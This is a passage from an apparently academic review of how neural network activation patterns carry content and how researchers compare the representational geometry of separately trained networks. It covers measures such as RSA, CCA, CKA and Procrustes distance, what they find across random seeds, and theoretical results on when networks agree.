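where p(x, y) is the share of all inputs that belong to the class and fall in the region. The region's content is the class with the largest contribution. Suppose there are five red and five green samples, and all the reds plus one green fall in the first region. For red, the contribution is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.37. For green, it is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3), or about −0.16. The region therefore represents red, and the network misrepresents the stray green sample.

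This approach does not require deciding where a cluster ends, and it assigns misclassified samples to a region. But a region can be far larger than the part that real inputs occupy. Townsend found that patterns in trained colour networks tend to gather near the corners and edges of activation space. Also, because the outputs define the regions, a grouping that no output marks, such as NETtalk's vowels, has no region of its own and would have to be a union of many smaller ones.

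Townsend raises another problem for both clusters and polytopes. A network processes individual patterns, not regions, so a region cannot cause anything. One can avoid this problem by saying that every pattern in the region has the same content. But then the differences between those patterns have no content, whereas on the next theory they do.

### Structural resemblance

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argued in papers from 2004 and 2006 that activation patterns represent things by resembling them, as a map does. If city A is closer to city B than to city C, then A's point on the map is closer to B's than to C's, even though the points don't look like cities. The relations on a map can also differ in kind from the relations they represent. On a weather map, for example, more closely spaced lines represent a steeper change in air pressure.

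A system V resembles a system O if at least some of the objects and relations in V can be paired one to one with objects and relations in O, so that whenever a relation holds between objects in V, its partner holds between the corresponding objects in O. For example, if the relation is relative distance, activation patterns for red, purple and blue resemble the colours when purple is closer to blue than red is, both among the patterns and among the colours. O'Brien and Opie deliberately keep the condition weak because they consider an exact match of all relations too strict a requirement.

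Resemblance explains why distances matter, but it doesn't easily explain what a particular pattern represents. Suppose the prototypes for five hues are evenly spaced around a ring, as the hues are on an idealised colour circle. The ring can be matched to the circle in ten ways, because it can be turned to any of five positions, with or without being flipped. All ten preserve every distance, but eight pair the prototype for red with another hue. Real spaces are less symmetrical, but the example shows that even a perfect resemblance may not determine a single meaning. As in Churchland's theory, the causes of a pattern must also help determine what it represents.

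Townsend nevertheless takes the colour networks as evidence for resemblance, because they arranged hues in a way close to the Munsell arrangement and partly agreed on the arrangement within each hue. Shea's and Azhar's theories leave out both facts. Townsend holds that the relations between and within clusters carry information, even where the network makes no explicit use of it. The philosopher Robert Cummins calls such information unexploited content.

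Researchers disagree about whether unused information counts as content. *Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) argues that structural similarity can set the conditions under which a representation is accurate, but that a system represents something only if it responds to whether those conditions hold, for example by checking several sources for consistency. A colour network that only turns each input into a name does no such checking after training. By this standard, its patterns would carry information about colour without representing it.

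Their account also suggests how clusters and finer arrangements could both matter. They describe similarity as a match between two ways of classifying things. In the colour network, one classification sorts samples by colour name and the other sorts activation patterns by cluster. The match is perfect if each pattern lies in the red cluster exactly when the sample that produced it is red, and likewise for the other names. The same patterns could also match other classifications, such as light and dark, through their positions within the clusters. Mamak and Miłkowski allow partial matches too, which is realistic but means that a match shows little unless one says how close it is.

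Even a simple network uses some of the information in the arrangement. The output layer takes the pattern itself as input, so red A and red B, which lie in different parts of one cluster, produce slightly different activities in the red output unit. The arrangement of whole clusters probably affects errors too. If purple lies beside blue, the network is more likely to misclassify an unusual purple sample as blue than as green. This can't be predicted from knowing only which samples cluster together.

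Townsend's small face networks have similar clusters in different arrangements. In Shea's theory the networks have the same contents, whereas in Churchland's and in O'Brien and Opie's their contents largely differ. Shea's theory seems better for explaining how they all name the right person, because the arrangement is irrelevant to that. But the arrangement may matter a great deal for which two people a network is likely to confuse, and the networks' arrangements have little in common.

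## Later measures of shared geometry and what they find across random seeds

The prototypes in Townsend's small face networks looked almost unrelated by one measure and nearly identical by another, so whether two networks share a relative geometry depends heavily on the measure. Researchers have proposed more than two dozen measures, which differ mainly in what they leave out of the comparison.

### How the measures work

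Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works like its forerunner, the Laakso–Cottrell measure, but leaves the choice of distance open. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* for neuroscience, where nobody can say which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron or to which small volume of tissue in a brain scan. Neuroscientists call each system's table of pairwise distances a dissimilarity matrix. According to Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, this matrix shows which distinctions between inputs a system emphasises and which it plays down.

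Neuroscientists often use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across the units. It doesn't depend on how strong a pattern is overall. In the colour network, red A's pattern of (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and the same pattern at half strength have a correlation distance of zero, although the straight-line distance between them is 0.46.

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for weighted sums of units that two layers have in common. It picks one weighted sum from each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over all inputs. It then picks a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer, with p units, has no directions left. The score is the average of the p correlations, or of their squares:

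CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ)/p

Before applying CCA, SVCCA discards the directions along which a layer's activity varies least. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) starts by subtracting a network's average pattern from all its patterns. It then takes the dot product of every two patterns, including each pattern with itself. If K and L are the resulting tables for two networks,

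CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied this score to comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They point out that the numerator also equals the sum of squared dot products between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, so comparing inputs and comparing units give the same result here. CKA cannot be negative. Networks X and Z from the earlier example, which correlate at −0.69 on the Laakso–Cottrell measure, have a CKA of 0.14.

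Procrustes distance rotates or mirrors one network's patterns until they lie as close as possible to the other's, and measures what is left:

d² = smallest possible Σ |yᵢ − Rxᵢ|²

Here x and y are the two networks' patterns for the same input, and R is the rotation. If each network's patterns are centred and their squared lengths add up to 1, d² ranges from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for patterns with nothing in common.

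Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only short distances. For each input, one lists the k closest other inputs in each network and works out what share of the lists agrees:

overlap = average of (number of neighbours on both lists)/k

A common version, Jaccard similarity, divides by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists instead. If two networks share six of an input's ten neighbours, the overlap is 0.6 and the Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. As long as each input's neighbours are in its own cluster, neither measure depends on how the clusters are arranged. Two of Townsend's face networks could therefore score well even if they differed in which people's clusters were close together.

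| Measure | Rotating or mirroring | Scaling all units equally | Other invertible linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | No effect | No effect | Change the score |
| RSA, correlation distance | Can change the score | No effect | Change the score |
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Can change the score | No effect | Can change the score |
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Change the score |
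| Procrustes, after scaling | No effect | No effect | Change the score |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean distance | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |

These choices can produce very different but correct descriptions of the same two layers. Suppose the patterns in two layers from different networks each vary along eleven directions. One direction has a variance of 9 and is the same in both networks. The other ten have a variance of 1 each and are unrelated. CCA counts all eleven directions equally, so it gives 1/11, or 0.09. CKA in effect squares the variances, which gives 81/(81 + 10), or 0.89. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.05, about halfway between identical and unrelated.

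Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore stretching. One argument for ignoring it, as CCA does, is that the next layer's weights can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues object that stretching affects training, because a network learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also observed that networks with different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. CCA gives two networks that match only in those directions the same score as two that match only in directions with very little variance.

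### What the measures find across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could be used to match a layer to its counterpart in another network. They trained ten image networks of ten layers each from different starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks, which should be the one at the same depth. Accuracy was 99.3% with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the versions of CCA, which is roughly chance or worse. In transformers, the design behind current language models, every measure, including CCA, did better than chance.

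A layer can pass this test without being very similar to its counterpart, because it only has to be less similar to all the other layers. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the two networks agreed only in a small part of each layer. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions. The networks were sorting images into ten classes, so much of the agreement there may again come from the shared labels.

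Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, distinguished how networks arrange classes from how they arrange the images within each class. They trained ten networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with the same images in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Each network classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of new images correctly. They then computed dissimilarity matrices for 1,000 test images at each of nine layers. For each pair of networks, they squared the correlation between the two matrices at each layer to get the share of variance the matrices have in common.

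In the first layer the networks were nearly identical. By the last layer, the shared variance had fallen to 44% with correlation distance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.67. This was about as large a drop as when they trained networks on entirely separate photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The prototypes still agreed well:

| Last layer | All images | Class prototypes |
|---|---|---|
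| Correlation distance | 44% | 88% |
| Euclidean distance | 74% | 95% |

Averages over random groups of images agreed less than the prototypes did, so averaging over many images does not explain the prototypes' advantage. When Mehrer and colleagues used only pairs of images from the same class, agreement fell with depth about as much as it did for all pairs. So the similarities between classes were mostly the same across networks, while the similarities between images within a class, such as photographs of dogs, differed. Townsend's colour networks showed a weaker form of this contrast, but the small face networks did not.

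The size of the drop depends on the network. A second design ended at 71% with correlation distance. AlexNet, a larger image network, fell to 62% in one late layer and recovered to 84% in the layer before the output. Switching off a random 60% of units during training, a method called dropout, raised the first design's figure from 44% to 65%. With 80% switched off, even the prototypes began to diverge.

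In language models, the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared pairs of 12-layer BERT models trained from different seeds. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. Under CKA, it was closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance fell in between and distinguished layers only if they were four or five layers apart.

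Ding and colleagues treat the result for projection-weighted CCA as a failure because two models that differ only in seed should be much alike, but this may be too harsh. Mehrer and colleagues found the same pattern in their image networks using ordinary dissimilarity matrices. In the later layers, a layer resembled its neighbours in the same network more than its counterparts in other networks. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, so adjacent layers share their network's peculiarities. Kornblith and colleagues' matching test cannot detect this because it only compares layers across networks.

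Changing the seed still seems to matter much less than changing the task. Yang, Yu and colleagues (*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, 2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with 13 words and a strict grammar. Some models learned to predict the next word, and others learned from corrections to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. For each objective, they trained ten models from different seeds and correlated the models' dissimilarity matrices.

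| Models compared | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, different seeds | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Grammar judgement, different seeds | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prediction with grammar judgement | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row comes from one main model of each kind, not from the sets of ten. Unlike the models that judge grammar, the prediction models were trained only on grammatical sentences, so the difference in objective may not explain the whole gap. The models that judge grammar share two labels, which raises their correlation. The prediction models have no such labels for whole sentences, so their correlation of 0.71 is better evidence of a shared arrangement, though about half of the variance in distances is still specific to each seed.

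### How a score can mislead

CKA depends so much on the directions along which activation patterns vary most that it can miss serious damage to a layer. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components, starting with the one along which the patterns varied least. Measured by CKA, the damaged layer was no further from the original than the last layer of a model with a different seed until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the damaged layer to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

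Procrustes distance detected the damage after about 85% of the components had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA detected it after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. The layer test ranked the two measures in the opposite order. A measure that gives more weight to small directions detects more real damage, but also more of the variation between seeds.

A single unusual input can have a similar effect on RSA. Suppose that the distances between 99 inputs average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and are uncorrelated between two networks. The hundredth input is 3 away from all the others in both networks. Only 2% of the pairs include this input, but they raise the correlation between the two full lists of distances from 0 to about 0.89. Correlating the ranks of the distances instead would give about 0.06.

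The directions along which a layer's activations vary most need not matter most to what the network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network that took 32 binary digits as input. One output had to copy a particular digit, and another had to report whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which is much harder to learn. By the end of training, the network got both right every time on new inputs. Yet in the last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one, and a plot of the two largest principal components showed two clusters, separated by the easy feature alone.

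Part of the reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also take more forms, because there are several ways to build it from simpler steps. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues counted all variance related to any combination of the four inputs, and the gap disappeared in networks trained on the hard feature first. Some combinations of network design, training method and task reverse the bias.

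Easy features can therefore determine the score when two networks are compared. If an easy feature has nine times the variance of a hard one, two networks that share the easy feature but compute entirely different hard ones have a CKA of 81/82, or 0.99. A network that computes both features and another that computes only the hard feature have a CKA of 0.11, even though the first computes everything the second does.

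Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, warns neuroscientists that such biases also distort representational similarity analysis (RSA). A more extreme case in the paper is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system that worked this way could carry out a familiar computation, yet the arrangement of its activation patterns would show hardly any trace of it.

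The choice of inputs can also create agreement between two systems' similarities. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrate this with two artificial systems that separate animate from inanimate things. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between two inputs, and the other's on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, inputs that were far apart also differed in angle, so the two systems' tables of similarities correlated strongly. For dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle did not vary together, and the correlation was low, although neither system had changed.

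Arrows drawn from a single point show why. Both systems separate two groups of arrows that differ only in direction, but only the system that uses distance separates groups that differ only in length. A high score on one set of inputs may therefore show that the two systems' features happen to be correlated in that set. Testing with inputs in which those features vary independently would expose the difference, but this requires knowing or guessing what the features are.

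With too few inputs, a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps cannot distinguish almost any two wide layers. For example, if a layer has three units and is given three inputs, some invertible linear map turns its three activation patterns into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), unless the patterns lie in one plane with the origin. The same is true of almost any other network's three patterns, so the measure must give all these networks the same score. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the patterns are linearly independent and the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Some layers in image networks have more units than there are images in the training set.

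This proof does not apply to CKA, but having too few inputs inflates CKA. For two layers of p units with random, unrelated patterns for m inputs, CKA is about p/(p + m). With 1,000 units, that is 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. The inflation occurs because random patterns in a wide layer are almost at right angles to each other, so both layers' similarity tables have large values where an input is compared with itself and small ones everywhere else. RSA avoids this problem by leaving out those diagonal entries. Activation patterns in trained networks usually vary in far fewer directions than there are units, which reduces the inflation, but comparisons of very large models still need a correction for chance.

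### What benchmarks of the measures find

There is no general standard for how similar two networks are, so a benchmark has to supply one. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) uses six. Two are based on behaviour. Networks that differ more in accuracy, or in their individual answers, should also have less similar last-layer patterns. The other four are based on how Klabunde and colleagues built the networks. For example, networks trained on correct labels should resemble each other more than they resemble networks trained on random labels, and layers close together in one network should be more alike than layers far apart.

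Researchers applied 24 measures to 14 network designs for images, text and graphs (data about items and the links between them). No measure did well throughout. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few had used before, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance was consistently in the better half, while RSA did not stand out.

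Even for one network design, the ranking of the measures depends on the test. The table gives results for BERT models that classify film reviews and for an image network. A score of 1 means that a measure separates the groups of networks perfectly. In the shortcut test, the groups differ in the extent to which their training data contained an artificial clue to the right answer.

| Test and network | CKA | Jaccard similarity |
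|---|---|---|
| Random labels, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts, BERT | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Random labels, image network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts, image network | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seemingly minor details of a measure can matter as much as the choice of measure. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in that one first scales each network's patterns to the same total size. On random labels in BERT, the version with scaling scores 0.49 and the version without it scores 0.86. The overall size of the activity evidently carries information about how these models were trained, and scaling removes that information.

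For networks that differ only in seed, similarity scores are only weakly related to differences in accuracy. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) correlated the two for each measure across the 45 pairs formed from ten seeds. For CKA, the rank correlation was 0.48 in SmolLM2, a language model, but −0.06 in BERT and between −0.20 and 0.36 in four image networks. With 45 pairs, a correlation below about 0.3 is hard to tell from chance. Their own version of CKA, which combines several layers, reached 0.58 and 0.43 in the two language models, but only 0.06 to 0.27 in the image networks.

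These weak results may be partly due to how the measures were tested. Two networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that even networks with identical behaviour may differ internally, and a measure that correctly detected such a difference would score lower.

Studies that compare decisions instead of patterns also disagree. Earlier studies measured how consistently two systems make errors on the same images, and concluded that image networks are much more alike than people are. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares the internal quantities that two systems base their choices on, and finds that the networks are not significantly more alike than two monkeys are.

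A high score between two networks is also weak evidence that they will compare similarly with a third system. Yang and colleagues scanned 102 people as they learned the artificial language, and mapped how well each model's dissimilarity matrix matched activity across the brain. The maps for prediction models with different seeds correlated at about 0.86. The maps for models that judge grammar correlated at only 0.11 to 0.13, although those models' dissimilarity matrices agreed with each other slightly better than the prediction models' did. This can happen because a model's match with the brain can depend on the part of the geometry that differs between seeds. If two models correlate at 0.76 and one of them correlates with a brain region at 0.1, the other's correlation with that region could be anything from −0.57 to 0.72.

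## What makes separately trained networks agree, and when they need not

Separately trained networks often share part of their relative geometry, but it isn't obvious why they agree at all or why they agree only partly. Exact answers exist mainly for simplified networks, and most explanations for the networks people use in practice are conjectures with some experimental support.

### Why the smallest weights give identical similarities

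In a linear network, each unit passes on its weighted total unchanged, with no S-shaped function or ReLU. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, but it still has hidden patterns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) proved in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that if two linear networks with one hidden layer compute the same outputs with the lowest possible sum of squared weights, their similarity matrices, which list the dot product of every two hidden patterns, are identical. The distances between patterns are therefore also identical, because |a − b|² = a·a + b·b − 2a·b.

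A made-up task has two items, a red and a purple sample. Each has its own input unit, so the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correct outputs are (5, 4) and (4, 5). Four networks, each with two hidden units, produce exactly these outputs.

| Network | Pattern for red | Pattern for purple | Dot product | Cosine | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.80 | 20 |
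| 2 | (2, −1) | (2.2, 0.4) | 4 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| 4 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 40 | 0.98 | 84 |

Networks 1 and 2 solve the task with the smallest weights. In network 1, each unit responds more strongly to a different sample. In network 2, the first unit responds almost equally to both samples, so most of the difference between their activation patterns comes from the second unit. The two patterns still have the same lengths and the same angle between them in both networks, because network 2 is a rotated copy of network 1. In networks 3 and 4, which have larger weights, the patterns for the two samples look unrelated or nearly identical.

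To see why, let W₁ be the table of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the table of weights out of it. The task fixes only their product, which a singular value decomposition splits into three parts:

W₂W₁ = USVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction among the inputs, the matching column of U is a direction among the outputs, and the matching diagonal entry of S is the strength of the link between them. In the example, one link represents what the samples share and has a strength of 9, because the inputs add up to (1, 1) and the outputs to (9, 9). The other represents how the samples differ and has a strength of 1, because the difference is (1, −1) for both inputs and outputs.

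As with any two linear layers, an invertible matrix Q can transform the hidden patterns if the second layer undoes it:

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Q⁻¹

If X holds the inputs, one per column, the hidden patterns are H = W₁X and their similarity matrix is

HᵀH = XᵀV√S (QᵀQ) √S VᵀX

The similarity matrices of different networks can differ only through the factor QᵀQ. If Q only rotates or reflects the space, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so every such network has the same similarity matrix, XᵀVSVᵀX.

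When the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, Q can only rotate or mirror the hidden space. Suppose Q stretches the hidden direction for a link of strength s by a factor k. The squared weights for this link then sum to sk² in the first layer and s/k² in the second. Their total is smallest at k = 1, where it is 2s, so the minimum in the example is 2 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 20. Network 3 has k² = 1/9 for the common direction, which gives 9 × (1/9 + 9) + 2 = 84. The full proof also rules out any Q that skews the space.

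Training does not always find the smallest weights. One reason, which Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, is that the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ never changes if training moves in infinitely small steps. This difference is zero for the smallest weights. It stays near zero if the starting weights are tiny, but large starting weights create an imbalance that training cannot remove.

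Saxe and colleagues trained four networks, each with 32 hidden units, to learn seven features of four items. Two networks started from weights close to zero. Their units ended up tuned differently, but their similarity matrices were nearly identical. The other two started from weights about 5,000 times larger and learned the same outputs, but their similarity matrices differed.

If the inputs are also uncorrelated and equally variable, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the hidden layer's. In the example, the two outputs have a cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the hidden patterns. Saxe and colleagues speculate that humans and monkeys have similar neural similarity matrices because both learn nearly optimally in a common environment. The proof gives no reason to think that brains minimise the strength of their connections.

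### Same outputs, different similarities

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the ways a linear network with one hidden layer can solve a task. They assume that training minimises squared error and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, but they assume nothing about the data. Whether two solutions must have the same similarity matrix depends on what they minimise besides squared error.

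| Also minimised | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Size of the overall map, W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Hidden activity and output weights | Unique, and reflects the correct outputs |
| All weights | Unique, and reflects both inputs and correct outputs |

The last two rows coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Otherwise, two networks can each be optimal in a different sense and agree only imperfectly.

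A network's hidden patterns can be almost arbitrary even when it performs its task correctly. Braun and colleagues constructed a linear network that correctly placed items in a hierarchy while its hidden patterns formed the shape of an elephant. They also altered a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, so that its patterns for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Every training image kept its predicted class, though the exact outputs could change. Even changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weights, could make the task's structure hard to see in the similarity matrix.

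Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, but these results don't explain why it favours some solutions over others. Accuracy on new data isn't the reason, because the best solution for a second set of data still leaves the hidden layer almost unconstrained. Robustness to noisy inputs isn't the reason either, because the extra error from the noise depends only on W₂W₁, which is the same for all four networks in the example.

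Noise in the weights does distinguish between them. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the average extra error grows with

|W₁X|² + |W₂|²

where each term is a sum of squares. In the example, this equals the sum of squared weights, so small random changes to the weights cause 4.2 times as much extra error in networks 3 and 4 as in networks 1 and 2. Braun and colleagues found a similar effect in ReLU networks for digits. Versions with rescaled, useless or duplicated units gave the same outputs as the originals but lost accuracy faster when the weights were noisy. Duplication did the least harm because noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

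### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also compute the same outputs in different ways without anyone designing them to differ. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which images to breed while an evolutionary algorithm modified the networks behind them. The second had an equivalent design but started from random weights and learned by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture.

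A unit's activity across all pixels also forms an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth wider without altering the rest of the skull. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it computes one regularity in several places, and "entangled" because those computations interfere with others.

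The trained network showed similar disorder along its principal components and under changes in random weight directions, so the disorder does not seem to depend on the choice of axes. The distances between activation patterns also suggest this. Two mirrored pixels have the same pattern if all units in a layer are symmetrical, but without this symmetry their patterns can be far apart, and no rotation of the axes removes that distance.

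The comparison is between an evolved network and a trained one, so it doesn't show that two trained networks would disagree. It also involves only a few pictures, and the evolved networks grew from smaller ones while people selected them. The idea that large language models are fractured in the same way is a conjecture. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for counting different things could explain this, but so could other weaknesses. Such errors are also harder to find in newer models.

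### When output probabilities fix the last layer

Identifiability theory asks how much of a model's inner workings its outputs determine. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) answered this for the last hidden layer of many classifiers and language models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. These models assign each label or next token y a probability of

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

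where f(x) is the last hidden pattern for input x, g(y) is the list of output weights for y, and the sum runs over all possible labels y′. For any two labels a and b, the denominators cancel, which leaves

log[p(a | x)/p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

If a second model gives exactly the same probabilities, its patterns f′ and weights g′ must produce the same number. With M hidden units and M pairs of labels whose weight differences point in independent directions, there are M such equations, enough to determine the pattern. It follows that

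f′(x) = Af(x)

with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

The theorem assumes that the two models' probabilities match for every input and label, and that both models have enough independent output weights. The second assumption requires at least M + 1 labels for M hidden units. Five colour names are enough for three hidden units, but ten image classes are far too few for 64. Language models usually meet this condition because they have many more tokens than units in the last hidden layer.

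Linear identifiability is weaker than having the same relative geometry. The representations of all four networks in the example are linear transformations of one another, but their cosines range from 0 to 0.98. They would count as equivalent under CCA but not under CKA. The theorem also gives no guarantee about earlier layers.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using SVCCA and found that the models' last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers were. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test it strictly, because the models differ in size and don't produce identical probabilities. In a separate experiment with image networks, similarity increased with more training data, more hidden units and longer training.

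### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real networks never have exactly equal outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues asked whether nearly equal probabilities guarantee nearly linear agreement, and proved that the answer depends on how one measures closeness. The usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, weights each label by its probability, so it almost ignores unlikely labels. But the proof of linear identifiability uses ratios between probabilities, even very small ones.

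Suppose one colour network gives a red sample a one-in-a-million chance of being blue and a one-in-a-billion chance of being green, and another network swaps those probabilities. The divergence between their outputs is only about 0.000007, but the logarithm of the ratio of blue's probability to green's is 6.9 in the first network and −6.9 in the second. Red may therefore lie much nearer to blue in the first network and nearer to green in the second.

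Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle, assuming at least M + 1 labels. The second model has the same clusters as the first but in a different order around the origin, and its output weights move with them. Larger output weights make both models more confident in the same correct labels. As the size of these weights rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the hidden patterns never exceeded 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore come arbitrarily close to perfect training scores and still have hidden patterns that no linear map relates.

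Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this. Nielsen and colleagues trained image networks with two units in the last hidden layer. The cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one network, and between those for cars and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their hidden layers was 0.55. This is evidence that similar performance isn't enough to make representations similar. It doesn't directly test the theorem, because the networks' output probabilities weren't close (their divergence was about 1.1). A cluster's neighbours also matter much more in a plane than in a wide layer, where all clusters can be equally far apart.

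A stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar hidden patterns. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares log-probabilities and does not discount unlikely labels. If two models are within ε of each other, their suitably transformed hidden patterns differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of hidden units and a difference of 1 means no similarity. For two hidden units, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25, and the two image networks were about 1.55 apart. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reaches a compatible result. It shows that nearly equal logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, imply nearly linear agreement in the last layer. How close to linear the agreement is depends on whether the output weights are sensitive to all directions in that layer.

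### Proposed causes in nonlinear networks

The data are an obvious candidate, since networks trained on separate samples may still learn from the same regularities. Umar and Laio (2026) derived the effect for linear networks in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. Each network learns the same linear rule from its own noisy examples. If α is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, and SNR is the strength of the rule relative to the noise, the correlation between the input weightings that two networks learn is

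ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

If signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.5 with twice as many examples as inputs and 0.91 with eleven times as many. It falls towards zero as the number of examples drops towards the number of inputs (α = 1), where a network has just enough freedom to fit its examples exactly, including their noise. With fewer examples than inputs, a different formula applies and the correlation rises again. The derivation assumes small starting weights, a simple form for the first layer's weights, and inputs that vary along the same directions in both samples.

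Umar and Laio found the same overall pattern in nonlinear networks and on real data, where agreement increased with signal strength and was lowest near the point of exact fit. Networks that did better on new data did not always agree more. The overall pattern supports shared data statistics as a cause of agreement, but the formula applies only to linear networks.

Other explanations based on data are more speculative. One proposal is that similarity matrices approach a shared table of how often things occur together, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that such a table may cover billions of data points, whereas activation patterns have at most a few thousand dimensions. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) suggests that networks may recover the variables that generated the data, up to a simple transformation.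 Networks that did so would agree with one another, but this depends on assumptions about how the data arose.

Harder tasks could make networks agree more because they leave fewer solutions. *Contravariance Theory* proves a version of this for networks with ReLU or a smoothed form of it. Suppose that, in each of two adjacent layers, an invertible linear map exactly converts one network's patterns into the other's. ReLU bends each unit's response at zero, and if the task depends on that bend, a mismatch between units would spoil the linear agreement in the next layer. The units that the task requires must therefore match one to one, apart from scale. If a task requires at least 80 such units in a layer of 100, at least 80% of the layer's units must match.

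Further theorems in the same paper show that if minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks agree linearly in the last layer, they also agree linearly in all earlier layers. This could extend identifiability beyond the last layer, but large networks are rarely minimal. The small number of neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds suggests that these networks are far from minimal. The paper's broader conclusion, that brains and artificial networks probably had to converge, goes beyond what the theorems prove.

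A preference for simple solutions has been proved only in special cases, such as Saxe and colleagues' linear networks with small starting weights. In nonlinear networks, the evidence is indirect. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths to sort points in a plane, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar outputs and hidden patterns. The researchers suggest that larger networks have a stronger bias towards shared solutions, but changing the width affects more than simplicity. The skull networks show that training does not always find the simplest solution. The units of the evolved network produced only 24 distinct images, while those of a network with the same design trained by gradient descent produced far more.

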